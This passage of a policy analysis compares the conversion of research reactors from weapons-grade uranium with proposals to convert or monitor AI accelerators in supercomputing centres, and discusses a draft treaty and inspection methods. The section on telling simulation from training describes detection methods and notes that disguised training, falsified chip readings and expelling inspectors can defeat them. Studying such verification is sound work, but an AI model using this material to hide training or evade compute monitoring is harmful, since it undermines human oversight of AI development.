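Dispersed fuel would be dense enough for the European high-performance reactors except FRM II, but not for all the American ones. The US programme therefore chose monolithic fuel for all of its reactors, to save on development and share the cost of one production line. The NIST reactor and possibly the MIT one could have used dispersed fuel, but they had to wait for monolithic fuel, which was harder to make.

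### What went wrong in testing

A fuel plate has to withstand intense heat and the damage that builds up as atoms split. Engineers measure this damage by the number of fissions in each cubic centimetre of fuel. To serve all the European reactors awaiting dispersed fuel, a plate would have to survive 6.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> fissions per cubic centimetre.

The first tests went well, according to the National Academies. Argonne irradiated small plates of dispersed fuel without trouble. France's atomic energy commission irradiated full-size plates at fairly low power, and they thickened by only about 0.07 millimetres after 4.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> fissions. Then, in 2003, full-size plates failed in two experiments at higher power before reaching 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> fissions. Parts of the plates swelled like pillows. In a working reactor, a swollen plate could obstruct the cooling water, break and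 contaminate the reactor.

Researchers traced the failures to a reaction between the alloy and the aluminium around it. The reaction weakened the meat, and large voids opened inside it. When they went back to Argonne's plates, they found early signs of the same process, but those plates had been too small to pillow. The earlier full-size plates had survived partly because they ran at lower power and partly because they contained jagged particles made by grinding, which held the meat together better than the smooth, round particles in the plates that failed. No manufacturer would have sold the fuel used in that successful test, because grinding is not a practical way to make the alloy powder on an industrial scale.

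Engineers next added silicon to the aluminium, or coated the particles with silicon or zirconium nitride. The new plates lasted to 4.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> fissions but began to swell rapidly between 4.7 and 5.0 × 10<sup>21</sup>, even where the coating had almost stopped the original reaction. Researchers suspected that the alloy was recrystallising, and planned to heat-treat the particles and test them again.

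In monolithic fuel, many of the early small plates failed because the aluminium came away from the foil. A thin layer of zirconium between the two solved this, and later tests made the committee confident that the fuel could survive about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> fissions, roughly the most that LEU can undergo.

By 2016 the harder task was manufacturing the alloy fuel. Workers have to cover an ingot of the alloy with zirconium, seal it in steel, roll it hot and then cold into a foil, cut the foil to size and bond it to aluminium under heat and pressure. HFIR needs curved plates that contain a neutron absorber and fuel of varying thickness, and engineers had only begun to study how to make them.

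The manufacturer estimated that the new fuel would cost 81 percent more than HEU fuel for HFIR, 28 percent more for Missouri and about the same for ATR. It assumed that the factory would waste no more material than it did with HEU fuel, which the committee thought too optimistic. ATR and HFIR buy over 80 percent of the company's research reactor fuel. If these two reactors did not convert, the three smaller customers alone would have to cover the production line's fixed costs, and the price of each plate would rise sharply.

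One irradiation experiment takes two to four years from planning to final analysis, and a regulator then needs one to three years to approve the fuel. Many of the tests take place in ATR and BR2, so the programme depends on reactors that are waiting to convert. Some of the delay was avoidable. The National Academies found that the programme had not involved manufacturers enough in developing the fuel, and that weak risk management had probably lengthened the schedule.

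### How the deadlines moved

When silicide fuel became available in the late 1980s, officials expected to convert all the remaining reactors in good time and dropped the interim option of fuel enriched to 45 percent. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told operators to stop acquiring HEU once acceptable LEU fuel was available, unless their reactor had a unique purpose. The high-performance reactors still have no acceptable LEU fuel.

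From 2004 the programme set a date for converting or closing every reactor on its list. The National Academies collected the dates from budget documents.

| Year | Reactors on the list | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | not reported | 2013 |
| 2005 | 105 | 2014 |
| 2007 | 129 | 2018 |
| 2010 | 200 | 2020 |
| 2012 | 200 | 2025 |
| 2013 | 200 | 2030 |
| 2014 | 200 | 2035 |

Over ten years, the deadline moved back by 22 years. The programme had taken on more reactors, but this explains only the earlier delays. Between 2010 and 2014 the list stayed at 200 reactors, and the deadline still slipped by 15 years. The committee considered even 2035 "highly uncertain", mainly because of political obstacles outside the programme's control.

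The dates for the new fuel slipped too. In 2009 the programme expected to qualify dispersed fuel in 2010 and monolithic fuel in 2011. By the 2016 study, the programme's target for monolithic fuel was 2022, and the committee elsewhere gave estimates of 12 to 13 years.

The programme's June 2015 schedule implied that the MIT, Missouri and NIST reactors would convert in about 2027, ATR in 2029 and HFIR in 2032. The National Academies noted that the American high-performance reactors would by then be 65 years old on average. Operators accepted that they would have to convert but were not seriously planning for it, much as they would not plan for a new licence in detail 20 years ahead. The conversion chapters of the last two budget requests give no date for any of these reactors.

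### What the United States has spent

The federal budget combines reactor conversion with uranium supply, which includes diluting surplus HEU and selling the product, so the amounts below are higher than the cost of conversion alone.

| Fiscal year | Conversion and uranium supply, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | 166.7 |
| 2025, enacted | 143.2 |
| 2026, requested | 63.4 |
| 2026, enacted | 143.2 |
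| 2027, requested | 117.8 |

The request for 2026 was low because of a decision to stop converting the American reactors. The Department of Energy (2025) asked for no new money for six of them, so that NNSA could pay for "higher priority national security work". It planned to use money left over from earlier years to finish the irradiations under way and write up the data. The department attributed the whole $79.8 million cut to this decision, which suggests that converting the American reactors had been costing roughly $80 million a year.

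Engineers were still developing the fuel when the department made its request. For a conference session in June 2025, the American Nuclear Society (2025) scheduled talks on designing and testing fuel elements for the American reactors, including a talk on ATR's test campaign.

Congress rejected the cut and provided $79.8 million more than the department had requested, almost exactly the amount at stake. The Department of Energy's newest budget request, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, says the laboratories will spend the extra money on the American reactors through fiscal year 2027. The department plans to request between $130 million and $138 million a year for conversion and uranium supply from 2028 to 2031, but how much would go to those reactors is unclear.

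In 2015 an independent advisory group warned that the programme's greatest risk was its long schedule, because nobody could guarantee political support for that long. The support lasted another ten years before the department tried to withdraw it. In August 2026, GAO reported that NNSA was still supplying HEU for research reactors at home and abroad.

### Munich, Belgium and Russia

FRM II is the most awkward case for supporters, because its owners chose HEU long after the conversion programme had begun. The reactor has operated since 2005 and gives the Technical University of Munich one of the world's most intense neutron sources. The US programme had helped to develop the core's high-density silicide so that reactors could use LEU, but FRM II's designers combined it with HEU to get more neutrons from a smaller core. They had to get the HEU from Russia because the United States would not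 supply it.

FRM II's 2003 operating licence required the university to reduce the enrichment to 50 percent or less by the end of 2010. The German and Bavarian governments later extended the deadline to the end of 2018, and the university missed that one too. Even the 50 percent limit was demanding. The National Academies estimated that the reactor would need uranium enriched to between 50 and 60 percent if it used the silicide already qualified for LEU.

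The university now plans to use monolithic fuel enriched to less than 20 percent, which it is developing with the French company Framatome. Framatome completed the first two full-size plates in November 2026, according to World Nuclear News. They contain depleted uranium, which has even less uranium-235 than natural uranium, so they show that the factory can make the plates but not how the fuel will behave in a reactor. The partners plan to irradiate plates containing LEU in 2028. The National Academies' estimates suggest that irradiating and examining the plates and getting the fuel approved would take roughly three to six years after that. Munich is therefore unlikely to convert before 2031, even if the first test succeeds.

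BR2 is much closer to conversion. The Belgian nuclear research centre has submitted its safety assessment, hopes for approval in 2027 and intends to start converting soon afterwards, gHale reports. The reactor produces about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, the source of the isotope hospitals use to diagnose heart disease and cancer. It runs seven 30-day cycles a year, and operators can rearrange the core between cycles to suit different users, so engineers had to show that the new fuel would be safe in many different cores. More than a dozen specialists at Argonne have worked on the conversion, which has taken a decade so far.

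Russia had 32 of the 74 reactors in 2016, and its reasons for keeping HEU were mostly not technical. It had helped to convert nearly all the Soviet-supplied reactors abroad but had converted only one of its own, the Argus reactor in Moscow, in 2014. The National Academies reported that studies with American engineers suggested most of the others in Russia could be converted without losing performance.

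Soviet officials saw little point in converting domestic reactors, because a country with nuclear weapons already had plenty of bomb material. Their Russian successors trusted the guards at civilian sites, expected LEU fuel to cost more, and had other priorities, such as fast reactors and nuclear waste. Russia was developing a uranium-molybdenum fuel, but mainly to sell abroad.

Some Russian reactors also depended on others for their fuel. The two RBT reactors, which Russia wanted to use to produce medical isotopes for export, could have run on LEU, but they used partly spent HEU fuel from SM-3. SM-3 could not convert without losing performance, so none of the three was going to convert.

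The United States had paid for the feasibility studies and for the Argus conversion. In 2014 the United States and Russia largely stopped working together, and Russia would no longer accept American money for converting its reactors. Four more conversions the laboratories had planned were put on hold. No later joint survey seems to have replaced the 2016 count, so it is hard to say how many Russian reactors still use HEU in 2026.

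### A new American reactor that would use HEU

The United States is also planning a new civilian reactor with HEU fuel. The Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment is a small test reactor for Idaho National Laboratory, fueled by uranium dissolved in liquid salt. The power company Southern Company and the reactor developer TerraPower are developing it with the Department of Energy. The developers want to learn about a type of power plant that would not need HEU, but they chose HEU for the experiment because it allows a much smaller reactor, which they expect to build sooner and at lower cost. They intend to run it only briefly.

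Alan Kuperman, a nonproliferation researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, objected in Scientific American that the experiment would use more than 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the seven largest research reactors together used in a year. He argued that it would also damage the US policy of asking other countries to give up HEU, since they could claim the same exception. The laboratory began producing the fuel salt in 2025, but the reactor has not yet been built.

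The developers reasoned much as FRM II's designers did. In both cases HEU made a small core possible, and the people who wanted the core judged that its benefits outweighed the harm to nonproliferation. The experiment shows that the country leading the programme still makes exceptions when LEU would be inconvenient, although one short experiment does not reverse more than 70 conversions.

### How supporters reply

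Supporters answer that the reactors that are hard to convert are behind schedule but may still be converted. Engineers found the causes of the early failures, and by 2016 dispersed fuel had survived the conditions expected in the RHF at Grenoble, with a margin for safety. Operators have also changed their designs to make conversion easier. MIT agreed to remove the cooling fins from its fuel plates, and ATR's engineers moved a neutron absorber out of the fuel. Both changes simplify manufacturing.

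Few new research reactors use HEU. The National Academies knew of no planned research reactor in the IAEA's database that would use it. Two reactors past the planning stage were exceptions. France's Jules Horowitz reactor, then under construction, was due to run on HEU until a denser LEU fuel was ready, and Russia's PIK had just started up at very low power.

The National Academies committee proposed converting in steps to deal with the delays. A reactor that cannot yet use LEU can often use uranium well below weapons grade in the silicide fuel that manufacturers already sell. The required enrichment falls as the fuel gets denser. For example, a core that needs 27 percent enrichment with silicide at 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter needs about 22 percent at 5.8 grams (27 × 4.8 / 5.8). The committee made rough estimates for each reactor.

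| Reactor | Enrichment with qualified silicide | Enrichment with dispersed uranium-molybdenum |
|---|---|---|
| ATR | 35–40% | 25–30% |
| HFIR | 35–40% | 25–30% |
| Missouri | about 45% | about 35% |
| MIT | about 35% | 20–25% |
| NIST | about 25% | LEU |
| FRM II | 50–60% | 30% |
| BR2 | about 27% | LEU |
| RHF | about 27% | LEU |

Using fuel of intermediate enrichment reduces the danger, but proportionally less than it reduces the enrichment. A bomb made from 45 percent enriched uranium would need about 3.4 times as much material as one made from weapons-grade uranium. But the reactor would also use about twice as much fuel, so there would be more on site for a thief or a government to take. By this measure, the fuel is about 40 percent less attractive for making a bomb (2.0 / 3.4 = 0.59). The same calculation gives a reduction of almost 70 percent at 20 percent enrichment, so moving to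 45 percent would achieve more than half the benefit of full conversion. This measure leaves out how much harder it is to build a weapon with less enriched uranium.

The committee thought most of the high-performance reactors could take this step within about five years. It estimated that this would avoid shipping more than 3 tons of weapons-grade uranium over 17 years. It also recommended diluting the 20 tons of HEU that the United States had set aside for civilian research reactors, so that none of it would remain at weapons grade.

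The Soviet Union had already used stepwise conversion for its reactors abroad. The main drawback is that an operator may have to go through licensing twice, once for the interim fuel and again for LEU. Stepwise conversion could also weaken the 20 percent limit, which is valuable partly because governments have agreed on it. The committee accepted these drawbacks because the alternative was to "do nothing" for two decades. More than ten of those years have passed, and the conversion chapters of the last two budget requests do not include the plan.

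The interim step is probably the best reply to the sceptics, because it does not depend on a fuel that has yet to be qualified. Its supporters also concede much of the sceptics' argument. They no longer promise that the most powerful reactors will soon use LEU, only that these reactors can become less dangerous in the meantime.

### What the record predicts for computers

All the predictions for computers are inferences. The most likely is that the largest machines would convert last. Centres buy them for calculations that smaller machines cannot finish in a useful time, so their users can give up the least performance. A centre that already uses all the electricity its site can supply could not make up for slower chips by adding more.

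A programme might also find out late that its substitute does not work well enough. Small fuel plates passed tests that full-size plates later failed. Similarly, a chip could run simulations well in a cluster of a few hundred but less well than expected in a machine with tens of thousands, where the processors spend more time exchanging data. Building at least one full-size machine before promising any dates would be sensible but expensive.

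Technical progress would not necessarily speed up conversion. FRM II's designers took a fuel developed for LEU and used it to get more from HEU. Similarly, if engineers found a way to run simulations faster on permitted chips, the same method might also work on AI accelerators, and the gap between the two would remain.

Governments might also lack the motivation to convert. Russia saw little reason to remove HEU from its laboratories while it had a large military stock. A country whose companies were allowed to keep many AI accelerators could likewise see little reason to remove the smaller number in its scientific centres. Conversion would make more sense to a country that had agreed to hold very few accelerators of any kind.

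Computers would be easier to convert than reactors in some ways. Engineers can test a new chip in weeks or months, while an irradiation experiment takes years. Computing centres could also convert each time they replaced a machine, but a reactor operator can keep the same core design for half a century.

An interim step could help here too. A centre that could not give up its accelerators might accept fewer of them, or slower links between them, while engineers worked on a substitute. But from the first day, a compute cap would still need rules for the machines that had not converted.

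## The case for guarding and monitoring the existing hardware

Governments could also leave the AI accelerators in scientific centres and control how people use them. Many reactor operators have guarded their HEU, kept accounts of it and admitted inspectors for decades while experiments carried on. Monitoring could start on the first day of a compute cap because nobody has to invent a new fuel or chip, but it works only as long as the guards and inspectors keep doing their jobs.

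### Guarding HEU compared with eliminating it

Operators seem to have published little in defence of guarding, but their practice suggests how they would argue for it. A site can protect HEU with fences, access controls, staff checks, computer security and regular accounting of its material. It can also keep its stock small. The National Academies estimate that a 40-megawatt reactor running on weapons-grade uranium needs about 30 kilograms of fresh fuel a year. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of HEU as roughly enough to make a weapon. An operator who took several small deliveries a year would therefore rarely have enough unused fuel on site to make one.

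The National Academies preferred elimination because security can lapse. In 2015 the IAEA still found deficiencies in how some countries protected nuclear material, and many civilian reactors are small sites with less money than military ones. Once a country has diluted its HEU or sent it away, a lapse at the reactor can no longer expose it to theft. But the committee called elimination more effective only "once it is completed", so reactors that have not yet converted still need guards.

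Giving up HEU can reduce an owner's security costs, but the savings depend on how much protection the rules require for LEU. The US Department of Energy saved tens of millions of dollars a year by clearing potential weapons material from Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which included closing two research reactors. Russia's 1997 rules, however, required effectively the same protection for LEU as for HEU. The Krylov Shipbuilding Institute was the first Russian site to eliminate all its HEU in cooperation with the United States, and in 2007 its director, V. P. Struyev, expected no security savings from the removal. Russia later made its rules more graded, but it was still unclear how much a site could save. Similarly, a computing centre would have little financial reason to give up its accelerators if inspectors treated the converted machine the same as the original.

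Guards can protect HEU from thieves, but they can't stop their own government from diverting it. Other countries therefore rely on inspectors, who check a state's declared stocks with measurements and surveillance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. An earlier system, which focused on sites that governments had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite it.

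This record would not include violations that nobody discovered. Still, inspectors have done best with large sites that their owners declare, and a national supercomputer would be one. Baker also notes that nuclear inspections covered only research reactors at first and later spread to other facilities. Scientific computing centres might be a similarly good place to start.

### A draft agreement that keeps the chips in use

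Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and they want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

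The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each with the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. A set of chips in one place, or linked closely enough to work together, is a covered cluster if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in speed or memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to locate these clusters and bring them into declared, monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely.

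The chips would keep running, but the size of a training run would determine what its owner needs to do.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed, in H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about 2,800 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approval and monitoring | About 2,800 to 280,000 |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned | More than about 280,000 |

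The last column uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that an H100 trains in 8-bit arithmetic at half its top speed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so the ban would cover training runs of that size. A stricter limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would apply to further training of models that already existed when the agreement began.

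For a training run that needs approval, the owner would give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China, both physically present, would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could later ask for copies of the partly trained model, or pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

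### What the draft would ask of a supercomputing centre

Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among their examples of covered clusters. Their definition of an AI chip may also cover hardware built for other purposes, if someone could effectively repurpose it for AI. Even LineShine would probably count, although the exemption Sastry and colleagues recommend would plausibly spare it.

A centre would first have to register its chips, giving their location, type, number, serial numbers and interconnect. The government would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and permission. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so even returning a faulty accelerator to the manufacturer would need approval.

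The centre would also have to accept continuous monitoring on site. Inspectors could work there, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could require the centre to declare what its chips were doing and rerun some of the declared jobs to check. If the technical body could not be sufficiently sure that the hardware was not doing prohibited work, the centre would have to switch it off. A centre could therefore have to close if inspectors could not tell its simulations from AI training.

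Inspectors could make their task easier by limiting what the chips can do. The draft allows limits on numerical precision for this purpose, along with limits on speed and on the links between chips. A centre that mostly ran double-precision simulations might lose little if it could no longer use low precision. Its machine would then resemble a converted one while the restriction held, although it would still contain the original chips.

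Under another clause, governments should avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated non-AI hardware. A 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union similarly kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. Many supercomputers have one section with accelerators and another with only conventional processors, and scientists may use both for one project. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) describes protein design, for example, in which conventional processors simulate molecules while accelerators train or run an AI model. Splitting such a machine between two buildings would slow the exchange of data. Scher and colleagues call the clause "not strictly necessary" and accept that monitoring a mixed site may be less trouble than dividing it.

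The draft would not limit simulation itself. It encourages research on specific applications, including climate modelling, materials science and drug discovery. The technical body could also make exceptions for AI work it considered safe, which might allow some scientific training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP under supervision. But the draft does not exempt scientific centres from registration or inspection, and it contains no separate rules for them.

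### Telling simulation from training

A centre's records show which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long. Inspectors could skip small jobs if they added together all the jobs that trained the same model. The larger difficulty is that a banned run would take little of a big machine's time. A machine with 10,000 H100-equivalents provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs about 280,000 of them, or 0.3 percent. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7 percent of the machine's time.

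Monitoring could start with the electricity supply. When thousands of chips train one model, they all compute for a moment and then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulated data, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The meter needed only two readings a second and could sit outside the datacentre owner's control.

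These tests compared training with running finished AI models, which has no such steady rhythm. Simulations may be harder to tell apart from training. A climate model also alternates between computing and exchanging data, so one whose steps took about a second might look very similar to training on a power meter. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other work with a similar cycle would set off their detector.

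Ansari concluded in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics. No study published by then had measured its false alarm rate, but researchers have since published some figures. Other signals seem to help distinguish these workloads.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The 1,404 recorded runs, on nine types of chip, included 65 scientific calculations, such as simulations of many bodies attracting one another. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the harmless samples, most of which lasted 30 seconds. An inspector could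 judge a long job on many samples, which should reduce the errors unless one kind of simulation consistently resembles training.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 accelerator and took 10 million readings a second. They could distinguish between training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the model's parameters. The probe's readings are harder for an owner to falsify than the chip's own, but somebody has to install the probe and probably watch over it on site.

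These results are encouraging, but nobody seems to have repeated them on a full-size supercomputer running its normal mix of scientific jobs. All three teams found that some disguised training was harder to detect. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected it to be difficult to classify work from signals such as power if a well-resourced state was trying to cheat.

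Network traffic is a good way to tell training from running a finished model, which needs much less communication between chips. It is less useful for telling training from simulations, which also need constant communication. The pattern may differ, because simulations mostly pass data between neighbouring cells, whereas training combines results from all the chips. Inspectors might be able to use this difference, but they would have to test it first.

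Some jobs combine simulation and training. *Minos* (2026), a study of how to classify work on supercomputers, notes that scientists now add machine learning to molecular dynamics and protein folding. It also found that programs with similar readings on a chip's performance counters do not necessarily have similar power patterns. An inspector who identified a job by one kind of signal therefore could not assume that the others would match. Running the simulation and training phases separately, as *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* recommends for efficiency, would also make inspection easier.

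Inspectors could also ask to see the code. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, and that temporary access to code would make classification more feasible. This may be easier for scientific centres than for AI companies, because many simulation programs are already public. A centre could run its most common programs while inspectors recorded their signals, and the inspectors could then concentrate on jobs whose signals did not match.

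### Open access and classified work

National computing centres typically give time to scientists from many institutions, who bring their own programs, so the staff may not know what every job does. To detect a dishonest user, the centre can run a classifier on its own chips' readings without looking at anyone's code or data. If the centre itself or its government might cheat, inspectors need readings that the owner cannot falsify. Rahman and Tajdari consider both cases and conclude that the second requires chips with tamper-resistant monitoring. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and another 4 years to get them into wide enough use.

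Most people who run simulations might only have to fill in an extra form declaring their work, but those who train models would have to do more. A training job that used 100 H100s for 28 hours would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so its owner would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Medical researchers would have to give officials supervised access to their training data, although the draft requires safeguards for health records and forbids inspectors to take data away. Delays could matter as much as privacy, since centres may allot machine time months in advance. The technical body could reduce delays by approving routine scientific models as a class.

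The draft contains little about who may use a machine. Scher and colleagues mention that the coalition could bar countries outside the agreement from renting AI chips remotely. If it did, some centres would have to turn away foreign scientists.

Owners of sites that do classified work may not want inspectors in the building at all. For sensitive sites, which would presumably include the home of NNSA's El Capitan supercomputer, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that other members might consider this unfair. It would also give some of the most powerful scientific machines the least intrusive inspections.

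Arms control offers some encouragement, since Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were and accepted inspectors close to sensitive information. A power meter outside the building would reveal less than an inspector inside it. A fast probe on each chip could be harder to accept because attackers have used similar signals to recover the design of AI models, as Gargiulo and Kulp note. A weapons laboratory might fear that the probe would expose details of its simulations.

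### What happens when an agreement fails

People who favour conversion can accept that inspections work and still object that the hardware remains dangerous. Safeguards did not stop Iraq from trying to extract its HEU, and a government could similarly expel the inspectors from a computing centre and start training the same day. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 28 hours. It would take almost four months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold above which a 2023 order, no longer in force, required developers to report to the US government.

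Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. Their draft requires a country that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and to remove or disable its covered clusters first. That helps only if the country cooperates, and they cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They estimate that a country without AI chips or the means to make them might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They still chose to keep the chips in use for their benefits, and rely on the threat of sanctions and, as a last resort, military action. They also suggest stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

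If the substitute hardware really was poor at frontier training, a government with converted machines would have to obtain accelerators before it could train a frontier model. The delay would depend on what other chips the country had. The draft lets companies keep their accelerators to run existing AI models, so a government that broke the agreement could seize those. Converting only the scientific centres would then add little delay. If an agreement had already removed the companies' chips, the supercomputers could hold the largest stock left, and converting them would matter much more.

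A trial could settle part of the dispute. A national centre could run its usual jobs for several months and hide some training runs among them, while inspectors saw only the signals an agreement would allow. The trial would mainly measure how many training runs the inspectors missed, how many simulations they wrongly flagged and how much machine time they could not explain. On a machine with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the unexplained share of machine time would have to stay below about 0.3 percent.

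Even if monitoring worked perfectly, governments would need to plan for what happens after inspectors have to leave. They would need to estimate how long a dangerous training run would take on the seized machines and how quickly other countries could stop it. They would also need to test whether a remote shutdown switch still works when the owner has months to disable it. Monitoring might be enough if other countries could reliably respond within weeks to a run that needed months. Otherwise, the chips would have to be converted or removed beforehand.

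## The case that science now needs AI hardware

Converting a centre's accelerators would hurt scientists whose research is training and running AI models. Users of a converted reactor still get neutrons, so they have no reason to care how enriched the fuel is. But a biologist training a protein model needs the accelerator itself, because the work relies on the same low-precision matrix multiplication used to build a chatbot. Hardware that did this work well would almost certainly also be good at frontier training. If enough scientists are in the biologist's position, the comparison with reactors fails, because it assumes that civilian users want something other than the dangerous input.

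### Why simulation and AI now go together

In *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, Dongarra, Reed and Gannon argue that supercomputing now means numerical simulation and generative AI together. Simulations compute deductively from the laws of physics, while AI models learn patterns inductively from large amounts of data. Dongarra and colleagues think science needs both, and that many computational scientists resisted AI at first because they were trained to work from equations.

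A surrogate combines the two methods. It is a neural network that replaces a simulation requiring a lot of computation. Engineers looking for a better aircraft wing could build and use one as follows.

1. They run the full simulation for a sample of wing shapes and record the drag of each.
2. They train a network to predict the drag from the shape, adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the simulations.
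3. They use the network to predict the drag of a much larger number of shapes.
4. They run the full simulation again for the most promising shapes, to check the predictions.

Total cost ≈ (sample runs + checking runs) × cost of one simulation + cost of the network

Suppose that one simulation takes 100 node-hours, where a node is one of the many computers inside a supercomputer. Simulating 100,000 shapes would take 10 million node-hours. Using a surrogate network with 1,000 sample runs and 100 checks would take 110,000 node-hours of simulation, about a ninetieth as much, and the network usually adds little computing time. These numbers are only an illustration, but a reduction like this is why a laboratory with a fixed budget would want surrogates, even though the surrogate still depends on 1,100 full simulations.

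A surrogate is reliable only for cases similar to those in its sample, so the engineers can't use it to explore radically new shapes. AI can also work inside a simulation, for example by predicting which parts of the grid need smaller cells. The network and the simulation then exchange data constantly, so the centre could not easily send the AI work to another site.

### What AI does in each field

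Weather forecasting has changed the most. AI models trained on 40 years of past weather produce a ten-day forecast in seconds instead of hours. Dongarra and colleagues report that these forecasts are competitive on standard measures with the numerical forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five leading models on the same global record for 1979 to 2020. Each model took the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicted it six hours later. The researchers then measured how the error changed as a model trained on more data:

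L = αD<sup>−β</sup>

L is the average squared error, D is the amount of data the model processes during training, and α and β are constants fitted to each model. For the best performer, a weather model called Aurora, β was 0.51, so ten times as much data divided the squared error by about 3.2 and the typical error by about 1.8. For the weakest of the five, β was 0.34. Processing more data takes more computing, so forecasters have good reason to want larger training runs than they use today.

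Simulation is still necessary despite weather AI. The AI models learn from a record that combines observations with the output of a numerical weather model. Dongarra and colleagues also say that fine-grained simulations can now predict the emergence of rare, chaotic events such as tornadoes, while AI cannot. Predicting the climate is a similar problem, since a warmer world will differ from the past 40 years. According to Argonne National Laboratory, one team received a million node-hours on each of two American supercomputers in 2025 to predict the climate with an atmospheric simulation.

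The best example for those who say science needs AI hardware comes from biology. D. E. Shaw Research built supercomputers out of custom chips to simulate proteins. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI model that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, solved such problems on a desktop graphics processor, according to Latent Space. A laboratory with only specialised simulation hardware would have missed this advance.

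Many scientists now consider predicting the structure of a single protein a solved problem, but predicting how two proteins fit together is harder. In May, Biohub (2026), a research organisation, released a protein language model called ESMC and a structure predictor, ESMFold2, that builds on it. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 has a 50 percent success rate at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets, compared with 47 percent for AlphaFold 3. A predicted structure also does not show how a protein moves. One team received 1,228,800 node-hours in 2026 to study how a protein on the surface of HIV moves.

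Materials researchers mostly use AI to narrow their search. A neural network estimates a property such as stability for many candidate materials, and researchers then simulate or make only the best ones. Much of the training data comes from quantum-mechanical calculations, so a computing centre needs to run both these calculations and neural networks well. Dongarra and colleagues propose testing future supercomputers on this combination of quantum-mechanical calculations, surrogate models and large-scale screening.

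Other fields still rely mainly on simulation. INCITE (2026), the US programme that awards time on the largest civilian machines, gave one project 2.4 million node-hours across three supercomputers to calculate the structure and reactions of atomic nuclei from first principles. Researchers in such fields most closely resemble the reactor users who want only neutrons.

### How much machine time goes to AI

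Computing centres seem to publish the number of AI users more often than the share of machine time those users take up. The most detailed evidence comes from Perlmutter, a machine with 7,168 Nvidia A100 accelerators at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley.

For *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues recorded the activity of most of Perlmutter's accelerators every second during July 2024. Their data cover more than 135,000 jobs and 650 programs. Double precision accounted for about two thirds of all operations and 32-bit arithmetic for most of the rest. Ordinary 16-bit operations made up 0.5 percent.

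These shares assume that the chips' matrix units were working in double precision. Those units accounted for nearly half of the double-precision total, but they can also work in low precision, and the monitoring did not record which precision they used. Austin and colleagues made this assumption because other 16-bit activity was so rare, although their own AI benchmark used the units for 16-bit work. The units are roughly 15 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in double precision. If a tenth of their activity had been 16-bit, low precision would have made up about a third of all operations, but only about 2 percent of the time that the arithmetic units were busy. The share of time matters more for a conversion programme, and by that measure AI was probably still a small part of Perlmutter's work in 2024.

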